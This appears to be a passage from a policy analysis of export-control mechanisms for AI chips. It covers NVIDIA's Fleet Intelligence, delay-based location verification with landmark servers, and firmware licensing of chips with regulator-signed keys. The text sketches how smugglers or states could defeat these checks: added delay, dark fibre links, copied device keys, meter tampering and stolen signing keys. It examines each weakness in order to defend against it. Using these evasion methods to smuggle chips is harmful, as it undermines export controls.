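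Chip makers also need a reason to cooperate. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise access to export markets in return for specified security features, for instance by not extending controls to new countries. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that makers could also benefit directly by using such mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who link cheap gaming cards to train AI instead of using data-centre chips.

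Some owners have good reasons to keep their machines off the internet, such as protecting secret work. They can still install an update from a disk. Under Petrie's scheme, they would collect their chips' identity numbers, send them to the regulator by email or through a website, and carry the licences back to the machines. A chip without a fresh licence would stop, even if no one could contact it.

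Software that reports to a cloud service works less well for chips kept offline, because the service receives no reports from either an isolated chip or a diverted one and can't tell which it is. An owner could carry fresh attestation reports out of an isolated site by hand, but they would not prove where the chips were. The regulator would have to rely on inspections and on blocking further sales, both to address that gap and to deal with owners who refuse the update and the connection.

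### Objections to starting with a weak version

The first worry is that officials may wrongly believe an update has secured the chips and approve exports they would otherwise refuse. A weak mechanism could then do more harm than none. NVIDIA presents Fleet Intelligence as technology to combat smuggling, although the company earlier declined to tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling.

How serious this objection is depends on what governments give up in exchange for the firmware. CNAS would use early firmware as an extra precaution on exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion, and would rely on it in harder settings only after testing. If the firmware failed on those planned exports, the exporter would be roughly where it would have been without it. Petrie's main incentive for manufacturers is riskier. He suggests they might build the firmware if it let them sell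 to customers whom export controls now exclude. Those sales would all depend on the firmware staying secure, so the objection is right in this case. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence before they could roll controls back, and an update that is open to physical attack provides far less than that.

A weak first version could also help attackers defeat later ones, because it would give smugglers their first commercial reason to study chip security. A patch can fix a flaw in the code, but a method for disturbing the voltage or reading out a key may still work on later chips with similar circuits. This could happen with Blackwell, which kept Hopper's security processor.

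Without an early version, though, attackers would start learning when the hardware version ships, when mistakes are hardest to repair. Defenders can learn from an early version too, if they arrange to. Petrie wants researchers independent of the manufacturers to attack the design. He also wants a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws privately, and would like the manufacturers to fund it so that they have a stake in getting the design right. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of chips already on sale, which could be set up without waiting for new firmware. On balance, starting early looks better, as long as someone pays for reported attacks.

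The last objection is that the interim measure would become permanent. Once the manufacturer has complied with a software requirement and the regulator can point to it as progress, both have less reason to pursue the expensive hardware work. NVIDIA's removal of its mining limit is weak evidence against this objection, because it came when Ethereum mining ended, and demand for AI chips is unlikely to disappear in the same way.

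Fleet Intelligence is closer to the case that critics fear. In under a year, NVIDIA went from offering it as an option to announcing it as a requirement for some customers, but did not make it more secure. It is still host software that an owner can switch off. The usual remedy is to set legal deadlines for each later stage, which works only if the government sets them before the first version starts to look good enough.

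## Verifying where a chip is with a software update

Exporters and regulators lose track of a chip after its first delivery, which helps smugglers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up. Delay-based location verification could provide some of this information without new hardware. A landmark server, whose location is known, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

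*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares this method with more familiar ones. GPS can place a receiver to within about three metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and one research team forged them for about $200. Another option is to look up the chip's internet address or the wifi routers and phone masts near it, but one researcher fooled a method of that kind for less than $120. Timing gives a much rougher position but is harder for an owner to fake.

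### The check from start to finish

A later implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS study and on interviews with seven academics. The steps below combine its procedure with IAPS's advice on where to put the servers.

1. The operator of the system rents landmark servers in data centres. IAPS thinks several would be enough for a whole continent far from restricted countries, such as South America or Africa. East Asia needs roughly one for each major city or subregion.
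2. The landmarks calibrate the system by sending messages to one another. They know the true distances between them, so they learn how far a signal usually gets in a given time on each region's networks. They repeat this as the networks change.
3. The chip's owner opens the firewall to the landmarks. The chip proves its identity with its device key, and the first landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the place where the chip should be.
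4. Each landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number, and the landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest time. Congestion can lengthen a trip but cannot shorten it, so the shortest time says most about distance.
6. Each landmark converts its time into a circle on the map. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
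7. The operator compares that area with a register of where each chip should be. If the two disagree, the operator repeats the test over hours or days and checks network records. An inspector visits if the mismatch persists.

The random number in step 4 stops a chip from answering early, because the chip cannot sign a number it has not yet received. An ordinary internet ping has predictable contents, so a machine can reply before the request arrives and appear closer than it is. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes how attackers combine early replies of this kind with added delay to forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of their chosen spot.

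The landmark can do all the timing with its own clock, so the check doesn't have to rely on the host's clock, which the owner controls. Most GPUs have no internet connection of their own, so the host's processor has to relay the signed messages.

Signing also takes time, and each millisecond spent on it can add as much as 150 km to the estimated distance. A full attestation report probably takes too long to produce during the timed exchange, because the chip has to gather many measurements for it. The chip could instead send the report first and then answer the timed question with a much shorter calculation, as long as the secret for that calculation also stays inside the GPU.

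### Turning time into distance

Let *d* be the straight-line distance between landmark and chip, *v* the fastest speed at which a signal can travel, and *T* the measured round-trip time. The message needs at least *d/v* to get there and the reply needs at least *d/v* to get back. Anything else that happens, such as a detour or the chip's own processing, makes *T* longer. So *T* is at least 2*d/v*, which gives

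distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in ordinary optical fibre. A round trip of 5 ms therefore means the chip is at most 750 km away at the vacuum speed, or about 500 km away if the signal went through fibre.

The nearest part of southern China to a landmark in Singapore is the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away.

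| Round trip to Singapore | Farthest at vacuum speed | Farthest in fibre | Does it rule out China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Yes |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only if the signal used fibre |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km | No |

Light in a vacuum would take about 13 ms to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back, so a chip in Singapore has to reply within that time to rule out China. That should be ample if the landmark server is in the same city. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 ms, however good its connection. A slow reply fails to rule out China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there.

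The margin for error is smaller in Japan. In an example from IAPS, a company buys a chip for a data centre in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The measured round trip between the two cities is about 9.3 ms. At the speed of signals in fibre, that puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark. A circle of that radius around Osaka touches North Korea but not China, so the chip passes. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip rises to about 48.5 ms and the radius to 4,848 km, which gives the operator a reason to investigate.

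At the vacuum speed, however, the lawful chip in Tokyo would fail as well. Its 9.3 ms would allow it to be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is slightly closer than that. IAPS tested the vacuum speed on real ping times and thought it might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem here, which is why the number of landmarks an operator needs depends so much on how close the border is.

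Calibration gives tighter estimates than either physical limit, because real traffic takes detours and waits in queues. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve of distance against delay so that about 95% of the landmarks' measurements fall below it. About one measurement in twenty therefore comes from machines farther apart than the curve allows. This is acceptable for choosing whom to inspect, but a regulator making an accusation should use the physical limit, which has no such exceptions.

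Calibration also has to be local, because similar delays can correspond to very different distances. IAPS found average round trips of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times farther away. A delay that long, measured from a landmark in Seoul, would give almost no information about the location of a chip in Shanghai.

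### What an owner can fake

Any owner can make a chip look farther away by holding its reply back for a few milliseconds. If the owner delays the replies to some landmarks more than others, the overlap of the circles moves. IAPS cites Gill and colleagues (2010), who moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km in this way, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

That attack works against a system that tries to locate an unknown machine. It is much less useful to a smuggler who has to prove that a chip is not in China, because extra delay only enlarges the circles. IAPS would fail any chip that takes longer than a set number of milliseconds to respond, whatever the reason. A VPN has the same problem, because if a chip in Shenzhen sends its traffic through Singapore, the landmark's request still has to travel to Shenzhen for a signature and back.

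A wealthy owner can make a chip look closer than it is by leasing unused optical cable, called dark fibre, and running a direct line. The signal still can't travel faster than light, but it avoids some of the delay of the ordinary internet, so the chip replies faster than the calibration curve predicts for its distance. IAPS estimates that a strand between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, roughly 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a smuggler could spread over thousands of chips.

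A private line over dark fibre cannot beat the fibre limit, because light in it still travels at 200,000 km per second. A radio or laser link through air or space could, because its signal moves at almost the vacuum speed of light, but it would take more effort to set up, and converting the signal at each end adds delay. Even the limit set by the vacuum speed, which no link can beat, is hard to use near a border. To show that a chip in Gdansk is not in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the chip's reply within about 0.7 ms, including the time the chip spends signing.

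The worst weakness is that the test locates whatever holds the key, which may not be the GPU. A cheap computer in Singapore with an extracted device key can pass the test while the GPU works in Shenzhen. If careless design leaves the secret for the timed reply in the host's software, the owner doesn't need a laboratory to extract it. According to the outline, newer products that put the processor and GPU in one package have an advantage because they limit how far apart the two can be.

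### What the check would cost and what CSET recommends

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected the system to need several dozen landmark servers at most, and very tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, fifty servers would cost $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run, so total spending would pass $1 million in the third year. At the bottom, $1 million would cover about nine years.

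The estimate is reasonable for a system that only has to rule out restricted countries, but locating chips precisely would take more servers. The outline cites work that located machines to within 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, and with similar precision using 450 in the United States. On IAPS's figures, 450 servers could cost nearly $3 million a year. Other expenses include writing and testing the firmware, keeping the register up to date, and sending people to look at suspicious sites.

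This may explain why a newer study seems less optimistic about cost. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The study compares timed pings with physical inspections, other ways of geolocating a chip, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video, judging each on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible, with pings becoming the cheaper option as the number of chips grows.

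CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling harder, but thinks the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account of the study, CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell apart two data centres in one city, or to reliably tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

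The timing test can catch an owner who says a chip is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location doesn't reveal who is using a chip, which is a fair objection for the rented chips discussed earlier but not for this kind of false report. The article also claims that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, but that matters less for export checks, which could run once a day or once a week.

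CSET mainly advises pairing pings with physical inspections, and each covers a weakness in the other. A ping cannot show whether the response was signed by the GPU or with a copy of its key held elsewhere. An inspector can open the rack, but may be looking at a dummy with a serial-number sticker taken from a real one, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. The inspector could catch the dummy by connecting to the machine and having it sign a random number on the spot. To catch a copied key as well, the inspector would have to confirm that the signature comes from a working GPU.

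The study recommends letting each company responsible for chips choose its own method during a test period. BIS could then require whichever method worked best or leave the choice open. Companies might choose whichever method is easiest to satisfy. BIS could guard against this by testing every method on the same machines, some of them deliberately put in the wrong place.

CSET would be stricter about who holds the information. It wants a single body to know where every chip should be and to verify it, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise a chip could drop out of the records when it is sold a second time. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest when the results cast doubt on a good customer.

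### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence is a free NVIDIA tool, mostly for ordinary maintenance. Its program on the host reports temperatures, power use, memory errors and similar readings so that the owner can find failing GPUs. On the newer chips for which it offers attestation, the tool also checks the GPU's integrity daily or on request.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the information that the program collects about each machine, including the GPU's serial number and unique identifier, the machine's network hardware address, and its private and public internet addresses. NVIDIA says it collects the public address for auditing and for tracing outside access. The list contains no timings from landmark servers, and NVIDIA's introduction to the tool does not describe a timed location test.

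The public internet address is the item most likely to show where a machine is. If NVIDIA relies on it, the location check is much weaker than the integrity check, because a Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen could produce a genuine attestation report while its traffic reached NVIDIA through a Singapore address. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The signature would let an auditor confirm that nobody had edited the report after NVIDIA issued it, but not that the location in it was correct.

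In its statement of 30 November 2026 announcing the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, NVIDIA also said it will continue its own visits to customers' sites. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said which chips the requirement covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will receive the data outside audits. NVIDIA also has not given the total number of its GPUs in use, so nobody can work out what share the 100,000 covered GPUs make up.

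Some press accounts claim more than NVIDIA does. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses "server telemetry and communications latency" to assess where chips are. This may be right, because the program already exchanges messages with NVIDIA's servers and timing them would be easy, but NVIDIA's statement does not mention latency. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) describes "hardware-level location tracking", but when NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology.

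The requirement may still change behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in early November that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. That month, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, was worried about another layer of compliance for honest customers but said his company would certainly adopt the tool if that helped it win approval.

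### Signs that the check is failing

NVIDIA's program sends a regular signal to show that it is running, and the owner's dashboard shows when each machine was last seen. The owner can easily notice that a machine has stopped reporting, but it is hard to tell why. A smuggler may have unplugged it, though the release notes also describe harmless causes. In one bug, a stalled driver stopped the program from sending data. In another, a single undetected GPU kept a whole machine from sending its first report.

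One machine that stops reporting therefore means little, so the operator should look for patterns across groups of chips. IAPS suggests watching groups that share a buyer or a shipping company. If several hundred chips from one order stop reporting in the same week, or never report after delivery, an inspector should visit quickly, before the warehouse is cleared out.

A timed test doesn't work on chips that owners keep offline for good reasons, so inspectors have to check those chips in person. Under the outline, owners would report events such as reselling a chip or retiring a machine, so that an offline chip at least has a recorded history. A sudden rise in the number of chips that one buyer declares offline would be a warning sign, particularly if the buyer is a commercial cloud company, which needs a connection to serve its customers.

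If a chip's usual reply time jumps, somebody may have moved it, or its data centre may have changed internet provider. It is more serious if the circles showing where the chip could be, based on each landmark's reply time, do not overlap. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 ms and one in Tokyo gets a reply in 10 ms. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would have to be within 750 km of Singapore and 1,500 km of Tokyo, but the cities are about 5,300 km apart. Either two devices are using the same key or one of the landmarks is wrong.

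A landmark's error may be the work of an attacker. IAPS cites Jiang and colleagues (2021), who shifted a machine's estimated position by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the landmarks. Sheng and colleagues designed their method to tolerate some dishonest landmarks. The operator can also have landmarks test one another regularly, since their true positions are known and they already run these tests for calibration.

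Location tests clearly reveal a copied identity only if both the real GPU and the copy respond. A careful smuggler would keep the real GPU in Shenzhen off the network and let the copy in Singapore respond, so every result would look normal. The operator would then need other evidence, such as a building that uses far too little electricity for the number of GPUs reporting from it. Duplicate serial numbers are weaker evidence of copying than duplicate keys. An early version of Fleet Intelligence showed duplicate serial numbers for NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs because of a software bug, and a regulator who relied on them could have accused honest owners of cloning chips.

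False alarms could overwhelm the system. If the operator tests a million chips every week and one in a thousand fails despite being in a permitted location, it gets 1,000 false alarms a week. BIS, whose resources Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls "extremely constrained", could not investigate that many. Repeating each failed test removes alarms caused by brief congestion, but it does little about a cable fault that sends a region's traffic over a longer route for a month. Because such a fault affects every chip in a building, the operator should group alarms by site and test another machine there whose position it already knows. If that machine also appears too far away, the network is probably at fault, and the landmarks need recalibrating before anyone sends an inspector.

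## Licensing chips through firmware

A location check can show a regulator that a chip has probably gone missing, but the chip keeps working. Under offline licensing, the regulator would license each chip for a limited amount of use, and a missing chip would stop working once it used up its license because the regulator wouldn't renew it. Nobody would have to contact the chip, which matters because, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

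CNAS and RAND outlined the idea in January 2024. Petrie turned it into a minimal firmware design later that year and called the result a "somewhat opinionated best guess". Firmware licensing is still a proposal. In April 2026, Ansari put hardware-enforced licensing in a category for mechanisms without working prototypes. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but doesn't license them.

Two working systems come close to firmware licensing for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a laboratory device, a gate built on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure). The gate starts a job on a small AI accelerator only if a separate authority has approved that exact job and nobody has used the approval before. It works much like a licence check,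 but it is neither firmware nor part of a data-centre GPU.

### From start-up to the next licence

Petrie's licence is a small file that the regulator signs with a private key. It contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of the chip that may use them, and a number identifying the licence. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, so the licence in effect grants the chip a set amount of running time.

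After secure boot has checked the firmware, the chip does the following.

1. It looks in its non-volatile memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has already used, and grant a sensible allowance (a negative one would fail). The signature must also match the regulator's public key, which is stored inside the firmware.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for more licences and refuses to compute.
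3. If a licence passes, the chip records its number in secure memory and then adds the allowance to a usage meter.
4. While the chip works, the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

In step 3, the chip records the number before it starts work, which protects the regulator. If it started work first, an owner could use the running time, cut the power before the chip made the record, and start again with the same licence. With Petrie's order, the worst a badly timed power cut can do is make an honest owner lose a licence.

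Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can track them and he only wants to switch chips on or off. A chip probably has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, so that an owner would need new permission for any training run above a certain size. Counting operations would suit a treaty on AI development, but it requires a better meter. Export controls don't need one, because a stolen chip should stop regardless of what it is computing.

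A sudden halt could be expensive for a lawful owner, because the chips in a large training run depend on one another's results and one unlicensed chip could stall thousands. Petrie would let a chip store several licences and move straight to the next when one expires. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a chip whose licence has run out drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping, so the owner could still use it to find out what went wrong. A smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of about 100, which seems tolerable for an export control.

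### How long each licence should last

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts about 6.8 days of running time. The licence has no expiry date, so an owner could leave a chip switched off for a year and then use the licence. An expiry date would help only if the chip had a clock that the owner could not set back.

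Shorter licences let the regulator stop a chip sooner, but the chip has to record more of them. Recording each licence blows at least one fuse, however the records are encoded, so a chip with 100 spare fuse bits, which is within Petrie's guess of tens or hundreds, can record at most 100 licences. For those to cover five years, each must last about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10^15 cycles.

| Licence length | Clock cycles | Fuse bits needed for five years | Licences a year for 100,000 chips |
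| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1,826 | 36.5 million |
| 6.8 days | 10^15 | 269 | 5.4 million |
| 18.3 days | 2.7 × 10^15 | 100 | 2 million |
| 183 days | 2.7 × 10^16 | 10 | 200,000 |

Even the first row requires little more than one signature a second, which is easy to produce, but deciding who should receive them is harder. If the regulator's computer renews every licence automatically, a short licence only helps once somebody has noticed a chip is missing. Owners also have to deliver the licence files to their chips. A connected data centre could automate this, but an isolated one would need someone to carry in new licences every 18 days or keep a stock of them.

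A chip that stores spare licences can keep running for longer after it stops receiving new ones. For example, a chip stolen just after it starts an 18-day licence, with one more licence in its memory, could run for about 37 days.

Restarts are a bigger problem than the table suggests. In Petrie's minimal design, a chip loses whatever remains of its allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses up another licence and another fuse. A hundred fuses therefore allow a hundred starts, however long each licence lasts. A chip that restarts once a week would run out of fuses in less than two years and could then accept no more licences. Saving the remaining allowance would avoid this, but it requires rewritable memory that the owner cannot alter.

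Petrie also describes a version for chips without suitable memory. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. The chip doesn't need a permanent record of old licences because they won't match a new request. *Embedded Off-Switches*, which Petrie wrote the following year, uses 128-bit random numbers for the same purpose. It gives the chance of a new number matching an old one as about 10^-25, even after 36 trillion licences, provided the numbers are unpredictable.

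The request version also prevents stockpiling, since nobody can sign a reply to a request the chip hasn't generated yet. But the chip can't start until it receives the regulator's reply. After a power failure at a site with 100,000 chips, the regulator would have to answer 100,000 requests before every chip could work again, and an isolated site would have to carry each request out and each reply back in. For connected data centres, the request version still looks like the better choice, because it removes the limit on restarts. Stored licences make more sense for isolated sites that rarely restart their machines.

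### Weaknesses and the defence for each

The scheme has no effect on a chip that can still run firmware from before licensing, because that firmware doesn't require a licence. Once the owner has advanced the chip's rollback counter, the chip can no longer run the older firmware. If an owner can't produce attestation reports showing that the counter has been advanced on some chips, the regulator can refuse licences for the owner's other chips.

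Recording each licence's number stops an owner from using the licence twice, as long as the owner cannot restore the memory holding the record to an earlier state. Naming the chip in the licence stops the owner from using the same licence on other chips, but this requires a chip identity that is very hard to change. If a chip has no such identity, Petrie suggests generating a random one and keeping it in secure memory.

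O'Gara and colleagues describe licence numbers that start at zero for each chip operator and go up with each licence. If a chip keeps count by blowing one fuse per number, an operator with many chips would waste fuses in each chip on numbers given to the others. The regulator should instead number licences separately for each chip, and the owner's software should install them in order, because using licence 7 makes licence 6 invalid.

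Meter tampering is harder to rule out. The chip can take several readings of its own activity and check that they agree. Petrie says a failed check must have a destructive consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the current licence, because otherwise an attacker could keep trying. But an honest owner with a faulty sensor could then lose up to 18 days of use, so the regulator needs a quick way to issue a replacement.

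An owner might also use the chip without triggering the check on the meter, or disable the halt itself. To address the first problem, Petrie would tie the check to operations that the chip performs constantly and that are hard to switch off. For the second, he says only that the defence depends on the implementation. Only the chip maker has the information to fill this gap, which is the largest in the design because even a perfect licence is useless if the chip can keep running after a failed check.

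To limit stockpiling, Petrie proposes requiring a signed report that a chip has used its earlier licences before it receives more. He rates this feature as only medium importance. It deserves a higher rating for a regulator that wants to halt chips in an emergency, because chips can keep running until they use up their stockpiled licences. Until chips can produce the report, the regulator can limit how many licences it issues in advance.

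None of these defences stops a smuggler from lying on the application. A front company in Singapore could request licences for chips it has smuggled to Shenzhen, then email the licences there, and they would work. Before each renewal, the regulator therefore needs evidence of where the chip is, from a timed location check or an inspection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a similar condition for workloads, with new licences issued only after auditors have received evidence that earlier use followed the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a device that locks itself if it can't verify that it is close enough to an authorised landmark server. This would react faster than a check at renewal, but a network fault could stop lawful chips.

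### Who signs what

The scheme depends on two private keys. The chip maker signs firmware with one, and the regulator signs licences with the other. Petrie's design separates the keys so that the chip maker cannot approve a licence by mistake.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips require periodic authorisation from the "compute provider". If that means the cloud company that owns the chips, the requirement would not restrain a company that hides its customers, because the company would be authorising itself. For export controls, it is better for a regulator to give the authorisation.

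The chip maker's key is more powerful than the regulator's. The chip recognises the regulator by a public key inside the firmware, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key or remove the licence check. Someone who stole the chip maker's key could do this, as could an employee who slipped a backdoor into an official release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the concern that chip designers could also abuse their normal authority to sign updates, and concludes that other parties would need a secure way to revoke the designer's key.

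A regulator could require a second signature on firmware, either its own or that of an independent laboratory that has reviewed the code. The start-up check on chips already sold probably can't enforce this, because the hardware verifies only the maker's signature. The maker would have to enforce the rule in its signing process until new hardware could check both signatures.

Licences are easier, because designers can set the firmware that checks them to require any number of signatures. Petrie suggests that each licence be signed by several regulators, or by some fraction of those regulators, such as two-thirds. The number of signatures required affects the risks from both stolen and unavailable keys. As an invented example, suppose each of three keys has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable when needed, independently of the other keys.

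| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that the regulators cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, from a single key | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three keys makes both theft and outages less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all three nearly eliminates theft but makes an outage much more likely. Using several keys helps less if they aren't independent, for instance because all three offices bought the same equipment or hired the same contractor.

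When the signatories are governments, one of them may also refuse on purpose. *International Security Applications* considers how a state could escape a set of rules and then block any change to them by withholding its signature, and warns that even the possibility could make an agreement unacceptable to other states. Requiring only a majority of signatures reduces this danger, but a government in the minority must then accept that others can stop its chips. Ansari adds that nobody has prototyped multi-party approval for training runs, and that its designers still have to decide what happens when a signatory doesn't answer.

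Someone who steals a licence key can issue licences to any chip whose firmware trusts it. If someone destroys every copy of the key, nobody can issue licences, and lawful chips begin to stop working.

If the regulator's private key were stolen, the maker would release firmware with a new public key, and the regulator would sign only with the matching private key. Lawful owners would have to update to use new licences, while smugglers would keep the old firmware and use forged ones. Limiting the allowance would reduce the damage. If the firmware rejects any licence longer than 18 days, a stolen chip with 60 fuses left can run for at most about three years, even with forged licences. The request version has no such limit. The regulator should also log every licence it signs, so that a valid licence missing from the log would reveal the theft.

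If the key that signs licences were destroyed, chips on 18-day licences with no spares would all stop within 18 days, about half of them in the first nine. If each chip earns $2 an hour (another invented figure), 100,000 idle chips would cost their owners $4.8 million a day. New firmware with a new public key would restart them, but only if the chips were designed from the start to accept updates while halted. If the maker has also lost its firmware key, the chips cannot be repaired.

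*Embedded Off-Switches* recommends encrypted backups of the keys in several locations, strict control over who can enter those locations, and hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. It also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't expose all of them. Each backup gives thieves another copy to look for, so backups work best with a rule that requires several keys. The paper also recommends licences that last for days and an emergency route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device, in case the network connection fails.

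O'Gara and colleagues would store the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. That would stop the chip maker from replacing the key, but it would also prevent the repairs described above. A replaceable key in the firmware seems safer for a first version, which is likely to contain mistakes.

### Firmware licences against a state

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that firmware licences on current chips are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". They consider a government that has the chips in its own buildings and may spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want mechanisms to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Once a state had found an easy way to bypass the licence check, the check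 would not slow its training run.

This is a judgement about the threat that has not been tested, because there is no licensed chip to attack. Still, nobody in this literature argues the opposite. Petrie says that his design is open to physical attack and hopes only that attacks will be expensive and unreliable across thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* also says that firmware measures are not meant to be perfectly secure. Scher and Thiergart rate firmware licensing as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to three years, which is slower than Petrie's best case.

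They suggest adding tamper evidence such as security cameras. Under an agreement between two countries, inspectors from one would install their own cameras in the other's data centres and point them at the chips. The cameras would show whether anyone had opened a server, removed a chip or attached new equipment, which a state would have to do for most physical attacks. They would not need to show what the chips were computing.

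*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists further ways to confirm that the approved firmware stays in place. A verifier could send attestation requests at random times and demand quick answers, or a secure counter in the hardware could detect a firmware swap. Electricity meters outside the chip could show whether it had run continuously, and an unexplained gap in power would be a reason to inspect the machine.

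If the host government expelled the inspectors, the other side would know at once and could stop renewing licences. The chips would keep working until their licences ran out, or indefinitely if the government managed to unlock them. So the cameras mainly provide warning, and the licences might add some delay.

Physical monitoring, such as with cameras, requires access to a known building. A state that has smuggled chips into a secret site will not let anyone install a camera there. The firmware would then be the only defense against attacks by the state's laboratory, and exporters should assume that it would fail.

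### Tests before relying on the scheme

A limit can appear to work for years before someone removes it. In October 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported that modders had used a firmware flaw to lift a cap on AI calculations across three generations of gaming cards. A regulator should therefore test licensing firmware before approving exports that depend on it, and again with each new release.

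The first task is to list every component that runs code. *Technical Options* notes that several parts of an accelerator usually have their own firmware, and any of them might affect the meter or the halt. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for data centres that hold valuable model weights, requires AI accelerators to check a signature on all the code they run. Licensing doesn't require approval of customers' programs, but the regulator needs a complete list of the firmware. Testers should then try to install unsigned and outdated firmware on each component and confirm that the component rejects it. They should buy the chips on the open market, in case the maker's samples are better protected than the chips it sells.

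Testers would next submit valid licences along with altered, repeated and out-of-order ones, licences for other chips, and licences with impossible allowances. They could follow El-Hadedy's test with a language model, in which the FPGA gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated jobs. With no failures in 14,700 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for trials of that kind is below about 1 in 4,900. However, an attacker won't choose inputs at random, so the result is little assurance against a flaw that only one unusual input would trigger. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the gate's release logic behaves correctly for all inputs, and a regulator could ask the chip maker for a similar proof of the code that checks licences.

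The main assumption behind the gate is that resets are under trusted control, because a reset erases the gate's memory of past jobs. This would not hold for a smuggled GPU, whose owner can cut the power at any time. Testers should interrupt the power thousands of times, at every stage of the licence check, and confirm that the chip never gains extra running time. The same test would show how quickly ordinary restarts use up the fuses. In the request version, testers should also check whether the random numbers are unpredictable just after start-up.

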